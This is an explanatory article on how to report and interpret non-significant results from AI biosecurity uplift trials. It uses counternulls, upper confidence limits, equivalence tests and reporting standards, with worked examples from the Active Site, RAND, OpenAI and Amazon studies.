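| Power calculated afterwards | 36% for an odds ratio of 2, 73% for 3 | The trial would probably miss a doubling of the odds |
| Pooled Bayesian estimate | Risk ratio 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | A modest gain on a "typical" task is likely |

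So the trial is good evidence that the models did not multiply these novices' success rate by five or add 15 percentage points to it, but it did not rule out a doubling. Ruling out 15 points is useful because forecasters had expected a gain of that size, and Righetti's post for METR gives it as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find.

### Upper confidence limits

A safety assessment depends mostly on the upper end of the confidence interval. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* advises checking whether the interval around any non-significant result includes effects large enough to matter. An evaluator who needs only the upper limit can report a one-sided 95% limit, which is the upper end of a two-sided 90% interval. This limit will fall below the true effect in 5% of trials.

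For a risk difference, the textbook 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here that gives −8.8 to +6.1 points. But the formula assumes symmetric scatter, which is doubtful with nine successes. Hong and colleagues used Newcombe's method, which starts with a separate interval for each arm that extends further upwards than downwards when successes are rare. The model arm's observed rate is 5.2% and its interval reaches up to 12.6%, so the observed rate could be 7.4 points too low. The control arm's observed rate is 6.6% and its interval reaches down to 2.8%, so that rate could be 3.7 points too high. Both errors are unlikely to be this large at once, so the method combines them like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

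upper limit = −1.4 + √(7.4² + 3.7²) = 6.9 points

For the risk ratio, they used a score method, which takes each possible ratio, finds the best-fitting pair of success rates with that ratio, and measures how far the data are from that pair. For a ratio of 2, the best-fitting pair is 3.9% without a model and 7.8% with one. Those rates would produce about three successes in the control arm and six in the model arm, not very far from the observed five and four.

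This also explains an apparent contradiction in the table. Doubling the control arm's observed rate of 6.6% would add 6.6 percentage points, which is above the one-sided limit of 5.4. But the true rate without a model may be lower, and doubling a rate of 3.9% would add only 3.9 points, which is within the limit.

The choice of method matters with so few successes. Fisher's exact test is more conservative and gives a one-sided upper limit of about 3.0 for the odds ratio, which is close to the risk ratio when successes are rare. Evaluators should therefore name the method in the analysis plan.

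These limits account only for chance error. The epidemiologist Greenland (2025) warns in *Statistical methods* that interval estimates are too narrow when researchers choose their analysis after seeing the results, and that conclusions apply only to people like those who took part. Active Site's randomization and advance planning deal with much of the first problem. Its conclusions still apply only to people like its participants, and Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

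An upper limit is useful partly because readers can compare it with any threshold they like. *The Most Difference in Means* (2022) proposes a statistic for the same purpose, which measures how strongly a null result supports a negligible difference between two averages. Readers who disagree about what counts as negligible can all use the same published figure.

### Equivalence tests

An ordinary significance test assumes that the model gives no uplift unless the data show otherwise. Greenland (2026) points out in *Meta-statistics* that Jerzy Neyman, one of the founders of hypothesis testing, thought researchers should test whichever hypothesis would have the worst consequences if wrongly rejected. In an uplift trial, that is usually the hypothesis that the model is dangerous. An equivalence test therefore assumes that the uplift is at least as large as a stated margin, and rejects that assumption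 only if the data make it implausible.

To test a fivefold increase, the researcher calculates how often the model arm would do this badly or worse if the true ratio were exactly 5. The best-fitting pair of rates with that ratio is 1.9% and 9.5%, which would produce one or two successes in the control arm and about seven in the model arm. The observed counts, five in the control arm and four in the model arm, are 3.3 standard errors away, so the p-value is 0.0006 and the researcher can reject a fivefold increase. (Fisher's test gives about 0.01 for an odds ratio of 5.) A doubling has a p-value of 0.07, so the researcher cannot reject it.

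Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test for every non-significant uplift result, instead of a bare statement that there was "no significant difference". They suggest two one-sided tests (TOST), which establish equivalence only if one test shows that the uplift is below an upper margin and the other shows that it is above a lower one.

The second test can hinder a safety assessment. Suppose the upper margin is 2.8, the multiple that Anthropic considered acceptable in its own trial, and the lower margin is its inverse, 0.36. The Active Site data pass the upper test (p = 0.02) but fail the lower one (p = 0.11). Under TOST, the trial would be inconclusive because the models might have cut novices' success by nearly two-thirds, but that possibility is no reason to guard a model more tightly.

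A developer who only wants to exclude dangerous uplift can run the upper test alone, as medical researchers do in non-inferiority trials. If both use the same method, this test rejects the margin exactly when the one-sided upper confidence limit is below it. The limit therefore tells readers everything the test does, and also lets them apply their own margin. Even with a margin fixed in advance, a close result can depend on the method. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.06 for an odds ratio of 2.8, so the developer could not exclude that ratio.

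*Conditional equivalence testing* describes a procedure with three possible verdicts. The researcher first runs the ordinary test and calls a significant result positive. If the result isn't significant, the researcher runs an equivalence test against a preset margin and calls the result negative if it passes or inconclusive if it fails. The Active Site result would be negative with a fivefold margin. With a twofold margin, it would be inconclusive at the 5% level, which is a more accurate label than "no uplift".

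Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend that trials have 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. If 6.6% of novices succeed unaided, a two-sided test would need about 53 people per arm to detect a fivefold increase with that power, fewer than Active Site recruited. Detecting a doubling would take about 530 per arm. If only 1% succeeded unaided, detecting even a fivefold increase would take about 470 per arm.

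### The curve of p-values

The counternull, the confidence limits and the equivalence tests all come from the p-value function, the curve of p-values over all effect sizes. When the estimate follows a bell curve, a researcher can calculate any point on it from the estimate *b* and its standard error *s*. For a hypothesized effect β, the number of standard errors between the hypothesis and the data is

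*z* = (*b* − β) / *s*

and the two-sided p-value is the probability of landing at least that far from zero in either direction. For ratios, *b* and β are logarithms. The next table uses the score method instead, because the Active Site trial had so few successes.

| Risk ratio tested | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 0.62 (counternull) | 0.72 |
| 0.79 (estimate) | 1.00 |
| 1 (no effect) | 0.72 |
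| 1.5 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.14 |
| 2.62 (upper end of the 95% interval) | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.001 |

Someone worried about a 50% increase can see that the data fit it less well than no effect, but come nowhere near rejecting it.

In *Meta-statistics*, Greenland recommends printing a table or graph like this, and suggests ratios of 1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 as a standard set. At a minimum, a study that reports "no significant difference" should also give the p-value for a small but important difference. Greenland also compares p-values to coin tosses, where 0.05 is about as surprising as four heads in a row and the 0.14 for a doubling about as surprising as three.

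Greenland objects more broadly to "nullism", the habit of treating ambiguous evidence as support for no effect. One example is a 2017 study of antidepressants in pregnancy. The first analysis found a 59% higher rate of autism among exposed children, with a 95% interval for the ratio from 1.17 to 2.17. A different adjustment for other risk factors gave almost the same ratio, 1.61, but with a wider interval, 0.997 to 2.59, and a p-value of 0.0505. The paper concluded that exposure "was not associated" with autism. Greenland argues only that this result was no evidence against an association, not that the drugs cause autism.

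The counternull would have worked well there. It is 1.61 squared, or 2.59, which is the same as the upper confidence limit. The two are equal when the p-value is 0.05, and the gap between them grows as the p-value rises. The counternull is therefore most informative for results that narrowly miss significance and least informative for results like Active Site's.

Incentives can make nullism worse. Greenland notes that people with a stake in a treatment are biased towards reporting no excess of side effects, and an AI developer testing its own model is in a similar position. In toxicology, *Towards the dismissal of null hypothesis statistical significance testing* warns that relying on significance tests in risk assessments may delay identifying hazards. A full curve of p-values makes selective reading harder, but it is difficult to interpret for someone who reads only the abstract.

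### Why power calculated afterwards adds little

Researchers often respond to a null result by calculating the trial's power. Hong and colleagues did this and found 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds. This correctly indicates that the trial was small, but the calculation depends only on the size of the arms and the success rate in the control arm. Power would have been 36% whether nobody in the model arm had succeeded or 12 people had. With 12 successes, the result would still not have been significant, but the estimated risk ratio would have been 2.4 and the counternull 5.6.

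A p-value for the same hypothesis does use the model arm's results. For the actual data, the one-sided exact test gives p = 0.15 for a doubling of the odds and p = 0.05 for a tripling. Greenland (2012), in *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null*, recommends using such a p-value instead whenever a specific effect size is of interest.

High power can mislead readers more than low power does. Greenland imagines a perfect drug trial with 1,000 people per arm, in which 48 people on the new treatment and 32 on placebo have an adverse event. The p-value for no effect is 0.07, and the power to detect a doubling of the risk is over 85%. The estimated risk ratio is 1.5 and the counternull is 2.25. A doubling lies between them, so it fits the data better than no effect does. The p-value for a doubling is 0.20, and the data are about 2.3 times as likely under a doubling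 as under no effect. Yet many readers would conclude from the non-significant result and the high power that the treatment does not double the risk.

Power is also easy to manipulate. Greenland was an expert witness for the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over whether the epilepsy drug gabapentin increases the risk of suicidal behaviour. The defence's expert calculated that the trials had 80% power to detect a relative risk of 3.18. The calculation used the base rate from trials of all epilepsy drugs, which was more than four times the rate in the gabapentin trials. Those trials had only three cases, one of them on placebo. With the gabapentin trials' own rate, the power to detect a doubling of the risk was under 10%. The 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.11 to 41, which shows at a glance that the trials gave almost no information about the risk.

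Some researchers instead calculate power using the effect they observed. Greenland explains that this "observed power" is the p-value in another form, so it adds no information.

Later researchers can also combine intervals, which they cannot do with power figures. *Meta-statistics* describes three studies of cholesterol-lowering drugs and a type of brain tumour, with odds ratios of 0.72, 0.76 and 0.75. The third was not significant, and its investigators presented it as failing to support the other two. Combined, the three studies give an odds ratio of 0.75, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 0.90. Researchers could combine small uplift trials in the same way if the trials measured similar outcomes and published their intervals. Counternulls alone would not be enough, because a counternull does not show how much weight to give its trial.

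### The pooled Bayesian estimate

Hong and colleagues' pooled risk ratio of 1.42 is their prediction for new participants attempting a new task of the same type, with an 85.5% probability that the ratio is above 1. It comes from the same Bayesian model of all five tasks that gave a risk ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence. The model estimates each person's chance of success at each task from the task's difficulty, the person's skill and the trial arm, and it pulls the effects on different tasks towards their average.

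If the model's assumptions hold, a 95% Bayesian interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, which is how most people wrongly read a confidence interval. For a typical task, the Bayesian interval for the ratio is 0.74 to 2.62. Its upper end matches that of the primary outcome's confidence interval only by coincidence, since the confidence interval is for completing three tasks. For the three core tasks together, the Bayesian interval is 0.69 to 2.35, so it doesn't exclude a doubling either.

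Hong and colleagues describe their upper bound as "excluding effects over 2.6X" for the average task. The bound's reliability depends on whether the tasks are related as the model assumes, and the data provide little evidence about that. When predicting results it had not seen, the model scored −309.0 if it related the tasks and −310.8 if it treated them separately, a small difference (higher is better).

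The prior also matters. Hong and colleagues used priors that they call "weakly informative", and Greenland shows why readers should not rely on that label. A trial of ivermectin for covid gave that label to a prior that carried as much information about hospitalizations and deaths as 45 events in an ideal trial, when the comparison itself had only 61 events. An equally narrow prior, applied to Active Site's primary outcome alone, would supply more than four-fifths of the information. Hong and colleagues have published their code, so anyone can check their priors and try others.

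### How often each number understates the uplift

If a model really does help but a trial finds no significant effect, we can calculate how often each reported number would be lower than the true uplift. Hong and colleagues give a power of 36% for detecting a doubling of the odds. At that power, the true effect is 1.29 standard errors, assuming that estimates follow a bell curve and the test is one-sided at the 5% level.

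The result is not significant when the estimate is below 1.645 standard errors, which happens in 64% of trials. The counternull understates the uplift when the estimate is less than half the true effect (0.645 standard errors), which happens in 26% of trials, none of them significant. It therefore understates the uplift in about 41% of non-significant trials (26/64). In about 15% of them, the estimate is negative, so the counternull has the wrong sign.

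The one-sided 95% upper limit falls below the true effect in 5% of all trials. Those trials are all non-significant, so this happens in 5/64, or about 8%, of non-significant trials. The next table repeats the calculation for smaller and larger true effects.

| Among non-significant results | 13% power | 36% power | 73% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate is below the true uplift | 57% | 78% | 100% |
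| Counternull is below the true uplift | 46% | 41% | 48% |
| Counternull has the wrong sign | 35% | 15% | 4% |
| One-sided 95% upper limit is below the true uplift | 6% | 8% | 19% |
| Upper end of the 95% interval is below the true uplift | 3% | 4% | 9% |

The counternull is better than the estimate and much better than zero, which is always too low when the model helps. But it still understates the uplift nearly half the time, because doubling an estimate also doubles its chance error. Upper limits can be too low as well, as the last column shows. If a trial had a good chance of detecting the uplift but missed it, the participants' results probably understated the uplift by chance, so the limit is more likely than usual to be too low.

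Because an upper limit is cautious, it is often much too high. With 36% power, the typical one-sided limit among non-significant results is about 1.9 times the true uplift. A developer could reasonably object to a headline that gave only the limit, but printing the estimate next to it answers most of the objection.

### What the counternull still offers

The counternull's main advantage over an equivalence test is that it needs no margin, which helps in areas such as biological weapons, where nobody can yet justify one. An upper confidence limit needs no margin either, so this is not a reason to choose the counternull over a limit.

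A more practical advantage of the counternull is that readers can often calculate it themselves. *Computing Contrasts, Effect Sizes, and Counternulls on Other People's Published Data* (Rosnow and Rosenthal, 1996) is a guide for readers who want to go beyond a paper's own conclusions. For OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, anyone can double the experts' published gain of 0.88 points to get the counternull, 1.76 points. To calculate an upper confidence limit, they would also need the standard error or an exact p-value, and OpenAI printed neither beside the gain.

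Rosenthal and Rubin's definition of the counternull also covers comparisons among several arms. If a trial compares four models with a control arm, researchers can use a single test to check whether the five arms differ at all, and can calculate a counternull for the overall size of the differences. This is of limited use in safety work, because an overall difference has no direction. It could be large because one model helps people or because another hinders them. It would be more useful to compare each model separately with the control arm and report an upper limit for each comparison.

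The best argument for the counternull, and the one Bind and Rubin stress, is that it directly counters the claim that there is no effect. A reader who sees that an interval from −0.14 to 1.90 includes zero can conclude that there is no effect. That conclusion is harder to draw if the reader is also told that a gain of 1.76 points fits the data exactly as well as zero. When the estimate is negative, as in the Active Site trial, the upper confidence limit has to be used instead, to show that the data do not rule out a doubling.

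## Writing the result, and checking how others wrote theirs

The counternull and the upper confidence limit take one line each, so a report can print both. Their order matters, because people who retell a result often stop at the first number. A good results statement gives:

1. the estimate, with the count or average for each arm
2. the exact two-sided p-value and the name of the test
3. the counternull and the scale it is on
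4. the upper confidence limit, with its level and method
5. the smallest uplift of concern, or an admission that nobody fixed one in advance
6. the models, participants and tasks, and the dates of the trial

The upper limit has to follow the counternull at once, or readers could take the counternull for the worst case.

A report on OpenAI's GPT-4 trial could state the counternull result as "A gain of 1.76 points fits these results exactly as well as no gain." It should not describe the two as equally likely. Calling the results "consistent with" a gain of 1.76 points would be true but weaker, because the same is true of every value in the confidence interval.

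The abstract should include at least the estimate and the upper limit. *Quantifying Support for the Null Hypothesis in Psychology* examined all 137 non-significant findings mentioned in the abstracts of three psychology journals in 2015. In 72% of cases, researchers describing their own data had inferred that there was no effect, so the error often starts before any journalist sees the paper.

### Three published claims, rewritten

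RAND's press release on its red-team study was titled "Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack". A full statement of the result would read:

> Eight teams with a language model scored 0.22 points lower on average than four teams with only the internet (3.30 against 3.52 on a nine-point scale; two-sided p = 0.64). A loss of 0.44 points fits the data as well as no difference does. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.8. The study did not set a smallest uplift of concern in advance. Each three-person team had seven weeks to write a plan, which nobody carried out. The two models dated from the summer of 2023.

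The possible gain of 0.8 points is the useful number here. A press officer could have used the short title "Small study cannot tell whether 2023 chatbots help plan attacks", which is duller than the original but supported by the 12 plans.

For the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues published enough to fill in almost every item:

> Four of 77 novices with AI models (5.2%) and five of 76 without them (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, a risk ratio of 0.79 (registered one-sided exact test, p = 0.76; two-sided score test, p = 0.72). A ratio of 0.62 fits the data as well as a ratio of 1, which would mean no effect. The one-sided 95% upper limit is 2.2 by the score method, so the data rule out a fivefold increase but not a doubling. The novices worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Those with AI used the models that three companies then offered, with safety classifiers switched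 off.

The smallest uplift of concern is missing. The trial's target ratio of 2.15 was the effect that Hong and colleagues expected, not a level at which anyone had promised to act. For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The 2025 result is well below fivefold, and telling a policymaker that is more useful than saying "not significant".

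Amazon's claim is harder to rewrite. Gupta and colleagues report that the biological and nuclear domains showed no material uplift. For biology, the published results support this much:

> No rating met the preset criteria for material uplift. These required a significant gain of at least 10% of the rating's range, both in plans written from scratch with the model and in plans revised with it.

That reports the result of the rule and makes no claim about how much the model helped. To estimate that, a reader needs numbers for each rating. Gupta and colleagues show the differences in a chart and mark the significant ones with an asterisk. A reader can double a difference to get a rough counternull, but can't work out the upper limit without a standard error or an exact p-value, and the chart gives neither. One more table would solve the problem if it listed the averages, standard deviations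 and uncorrected p-value for each rating and, for revised plans, the standard deviation of each person's change.

The chart's caption includes a warning not to read too much into a rating that meets the criteria. Such a rating does not show, for example, that anyone could have carried out the plan. There is no similar warning about ratings that fall short, which are just as easy to misread.

A rewritten statement should also describe the participants and the model Amazon tested. Except in the nuclear domain, participants had completed at least one relevant college course but not a degree in the field. The model was a pre-release version, and its developers added safeguards before releasing it more widely.

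### Errors that a larger sample would not remove

Some errors stay the same size however many people take part, and p-values, counternulls and confidence limits do not allow for them.

Suppose 20% of people succeed without a model and 40% succeed with one, so the true gain is 20 percentage points. If a quarter of the control arm secretly uses the model, that arm's success rate rises to 25% and the measured gain falls to 15 points. A trial with 10,000 people would still give a very narrow interval around 15 instead of 20, and the counternull would be 30 instead of 40.

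If the organisers track who used the model, they can correct for this. Everyone in the model arm used it and a quarter of the control arm did, so assignment changed the share of users by 75 percentage points. Dividing the measured gain by that share gives

15 ÷ 0.75 = 20 points

The correction assumes that assignment to an arm affects results only through use of the model, and that the model helps the secret users as much as it helps anyone else. The same division turns the counternull of 30 back into 40. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, recommends comparing the arms as assigned for the main result and adding the corrected figure as a check.

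Unsuitable tasks can also produce a null result. If a task is so hard that almost nobody finishes it, as in the Active Site trial, a study has little chance of detecting the benefit of even a useful model. *Principles and Guidelines* also warns of tasks that do not match what the tool can do, which can make a model look useless when it would help with other tasks.

### Wrong advice in the Active Site transcripts

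A trial's result also depends on mistakes that the tested models happened to make. For their reanalysis of the Active Site trial in November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues reconstructed what each participant had done and when, and read the conversations with the models. They started with choosing the right DNA fragments and a method for joining them, a part of the molecular cloning task that needs no laboratory skill. They expected the models to be good at this, and the notebooks made it fairly easy to check what participants had chosen.

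According to the original coding, 60 of the 77 people in the model arm requested materials, and 56 of those requested the correct ones. Only 12 completed the task, so it looked as if most had failed at the bench for lack of hands-on experience.

But many of the 56 had ordered several fragments, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues recoded this step according to what each person used in their last attempt.

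| Model arm, cloning task | Original coding | Recoded |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right fragments | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a method that would work | not coded | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Successes as a share of those with the right choices | 21% | 41% |

In their last attempt, 31 of the 60 used fragments or a method that could not have worked. This figure counts participants' mistakes, and some participants may have ignored or misunderstood good advice. But Rodriguez and colleagues conclude from the transcripts that the models "frequently gave incorrect advice". As an example, they give a mid-2025 model that recommended the wrong fragments and method, where a 2026 model recommended the right ones. Their chart shows advice accuracy rising between the two dates. The older models also performed much worse with poorly written prompts, which is a serious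 weakness in a tool for beginners.

Rodriguez and colleagues say the success rate at the bench "could be as high as 41%". They need the "could" because people who chose the wrong fragments might have failed anyway.

The reanalysis changes how far anyone should apply the trial's estimate to later models, but it doesn't change the estimate itself. In the cloning task, 12 of 77 people succeeded with a model and 14 of 76 without one, and the recoded figures cover only the model arm. Suppose a newer model had led all 60 people to the right fragments and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded. The model arm would have had about 25 successes instead of 12, putting it 14 percentage points ahead of the control arm, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.04.

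This calculation is optimistic, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, 14 points is well above the upper end of the trial's 95% interval for this task, about nine points. The interval describes the effect of the models people used in 2025, so the higher figure doesn't make it wrong.

Rodriguez and colleagues ask in their title why the models "didn't" uplift novices. They could have asked "Why did so few novices with LLMs finish?", a question the transcripts can help answer.

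### Newer models and other users

Findings about language models go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By the end of that period, 44% of the findings had expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remained. Another 34% had weakened and 6% had strengthened. The expired findings were mostly about mistakes that newer models no longer make, such as miscounting letters or inventing citations.

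Queen and Zou tested the models alone and did not measure how much they help people. But a null result in an uplift trial can depend on the same sort of failure, so it may well become outdated in the same way. The date of the models is therefore part of the result, and a present-tense headline about "AI" omits it.

Even a well-run trial struggles to keep up with new models. In the post for METR, Righetti counts four new frontier models released during the Active Site trial, which cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Righetti suggests running such trials perhaps twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. Between trials, companies would rely on the quicker tests, and they would tighten their safeguards if a later trial found a problem. Righetti accepts that this approach fails when a company cannot undo a release, as when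 it publishes a model for anyone to download.

Trials also measure the users' skill along with the model's. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that experts had attempted. Yet the models alone often did better than the novices using them. The novices were not using all of the models' ability, and users could gain more simply by learning to ask better questions.

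This large effect does not contradict the Active Site result, because answering questions is a different task from handling cells and pipettes. Participants in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching. *From Protocol to Pipette* describes a route that neither trial tested, in which a novice designs an experiment with a model and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. This would remove much of the difficulty that held back Active Site's novices.

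Results for novices are also weak evidence about experts. Righetti thinks trials with experts are possible but harder, partly because expert teams are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define. OpenAI's trial included both groups, and the experts gained 0.88 points while the students gained 0.25. If all the scores had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the difference of 0.63 between those gains has a standard error of 0.72 and a two-sided p-value of about 0.38. Its counternull is 1.26 points, so the trial supports a very large difference between the groups as strongly as it supports no difference. The two groups also used different versions of GPT-4. *Principles and Guidelines* notes that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many people as testing the effect itself.

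### What current reporting standards ask for

Several of the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* would have prevented the misreadings of the RAND and Active Site results. Researchers should report exact p-values, effect sizes in their original units and 95% confidence intervals. They should set a threshold for practical importance before the analysis and consider an equivalence test when they expect little or no effect. The paper's table of permissible conclusions states that a non-significant result does not imply there is no effect unless power and precision support that reading.

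There is also a template for claims, which includes the population, the type of AI access, the estimated change with its interval, the comparison, the period, and a closing statement that wider conclusions need more evidence. *Principles and Guidelines* treats a claim that does not fit this template as a likely overstatement. "Current AI does not meaningfully increase risk" would not fit, because it has no population, estimate or period.

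The paper even avoids the word "uplift", on the grounds that it presupposes an improvement. Its preferred term is "treatment effect", which can be positive, negative or zero. The objection is fair for a trial like Active Site's, where the estimate was slightly negative. "Uplift" is probably too well established to disappear, but writers can report an "estimated change" with its sign.

For new claims about AI's effects, *Principles and Guidelines* sets the significance level at 0.005 instead of 0.05, to stop false positives from setting bad precedents. This could make null results more common. With five successes in the control arm, Active Site's model arm would have needed 13 successes to reach significance at 0.05 and 18 at 0.005. Seventeen successes, a rate 3.4 times the control arm's, would still have missed the stricter threshold. That threshold is a poor rule for a safety decision if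 readers treat every p-value above 0.005 as "no effect". The guidelines reduce this danger by telling researchers to grade the strength of the evidence rather than divide results into significant and non-significant. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations that deals mainly with tests of the model alone. McCaslin and colleagues say that its 28 criteria are not sufficient for uplift trials, for which they offer only preliminary advice, but many of the criteria are still useful for trials. A developer has to state which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether it chose those scores before the test. It also has to give a measure of uncertainty and explain what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

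The last requirement is a good test of a null result. If a developer reports that a trial found no uplift, readers can ask how many successes would have led it to report something else. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample answer in which an uplift of at least 30 percentage points is one of five warning signs, and three of the five would raise the risk level. The figure is only an illustration, but it shows why a threshold needs checking against the control arm. If 6.6% of novices succeed unaided, a fivefold increase adds only about 26 points and would not count as a warning sign.

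Many of the practitioners whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed also thought that writing a plan, without carrying anything out, was a "highly dubious" stand-in for a real threat. RAND and Amazon both used written plans, so a reader should know about this objection before looking at the statistics.

Neither the 33 guidelines nor STREAM's 28 criteria mention the counternull. RAND, OpenAI, Active Site and Amazon did not report one with their main results, and it is unclear whether anyone else has reported one for an AI evaluation. Researchers could add one without breaking either standard, but it could not replace the measure of uncertainty that both require.

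### The untested claim about readers

Rosenthal and Rubin's claim that the counternull "virtually eliminates" the misreading of null results is a reasonable guess about psychology, but nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests it. Such an experiment would show people the same result with and without a counternull.

A small experiment could test whether a counternull helps readers avoid mistaking a nonsignificant result for evidence of no effect. Researchers could write several versions of one abstract, giving some readers only the p-value and others the p-value with a counternull, a confidence interval or both. They would then ask each reader whether the trial had shown that the model does not help. If 72% of readers wrongly said yes without a counternull, matching the error rate in psychology abstracts, and only 10% did with one, then 15 readers per version would very probably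 be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 72% to 50%, would take about 100 per version.

The experiment should also test for new mistakes, since some readers may think the counternull is the most likely effect or the largest possible one. At least one version should describe a trial with a negative estimate, because a counternull suggesting that the model made participants perform worse might make readers more confident that the model is safe.

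### A checklist for reading someone else's null result

1. Find the number of people and the number of successes (or the average score) in each arm. If the report says only "not significant", it has not told you how large the effect might be.
2. Check whether the p-value is one-sided and whether the researchers corrected it for multiple comparisons.
3. Double the difference, or square the ratio, to get a rough counternull. With only a handful of successes, search for the matching p-value instead.
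4. If the counternull points to a gain, compare it with the smallest uplift of concern. If it points to harm, go straight to the upper limit.
5. Find the upper confidence limit, or calculate it from the counts. Any claim that the effect is small has to rest on this number.
6. Ask who chose the threshold, and whether they did so before seeing the data.
7. Note which model versions people used, when they used them and whether safeguards were on. Do not assume that the result applies to a later model.
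8. Ask whether the participants were novices or experts, how well they used the model, and whether they did the task or only wrote about it.
9. Reread the title and the last line of the abstract. If they say that the model "did not help" or "failed to" help, replace those words with the upper limit and see whether the conclusion still sounds reassuring.
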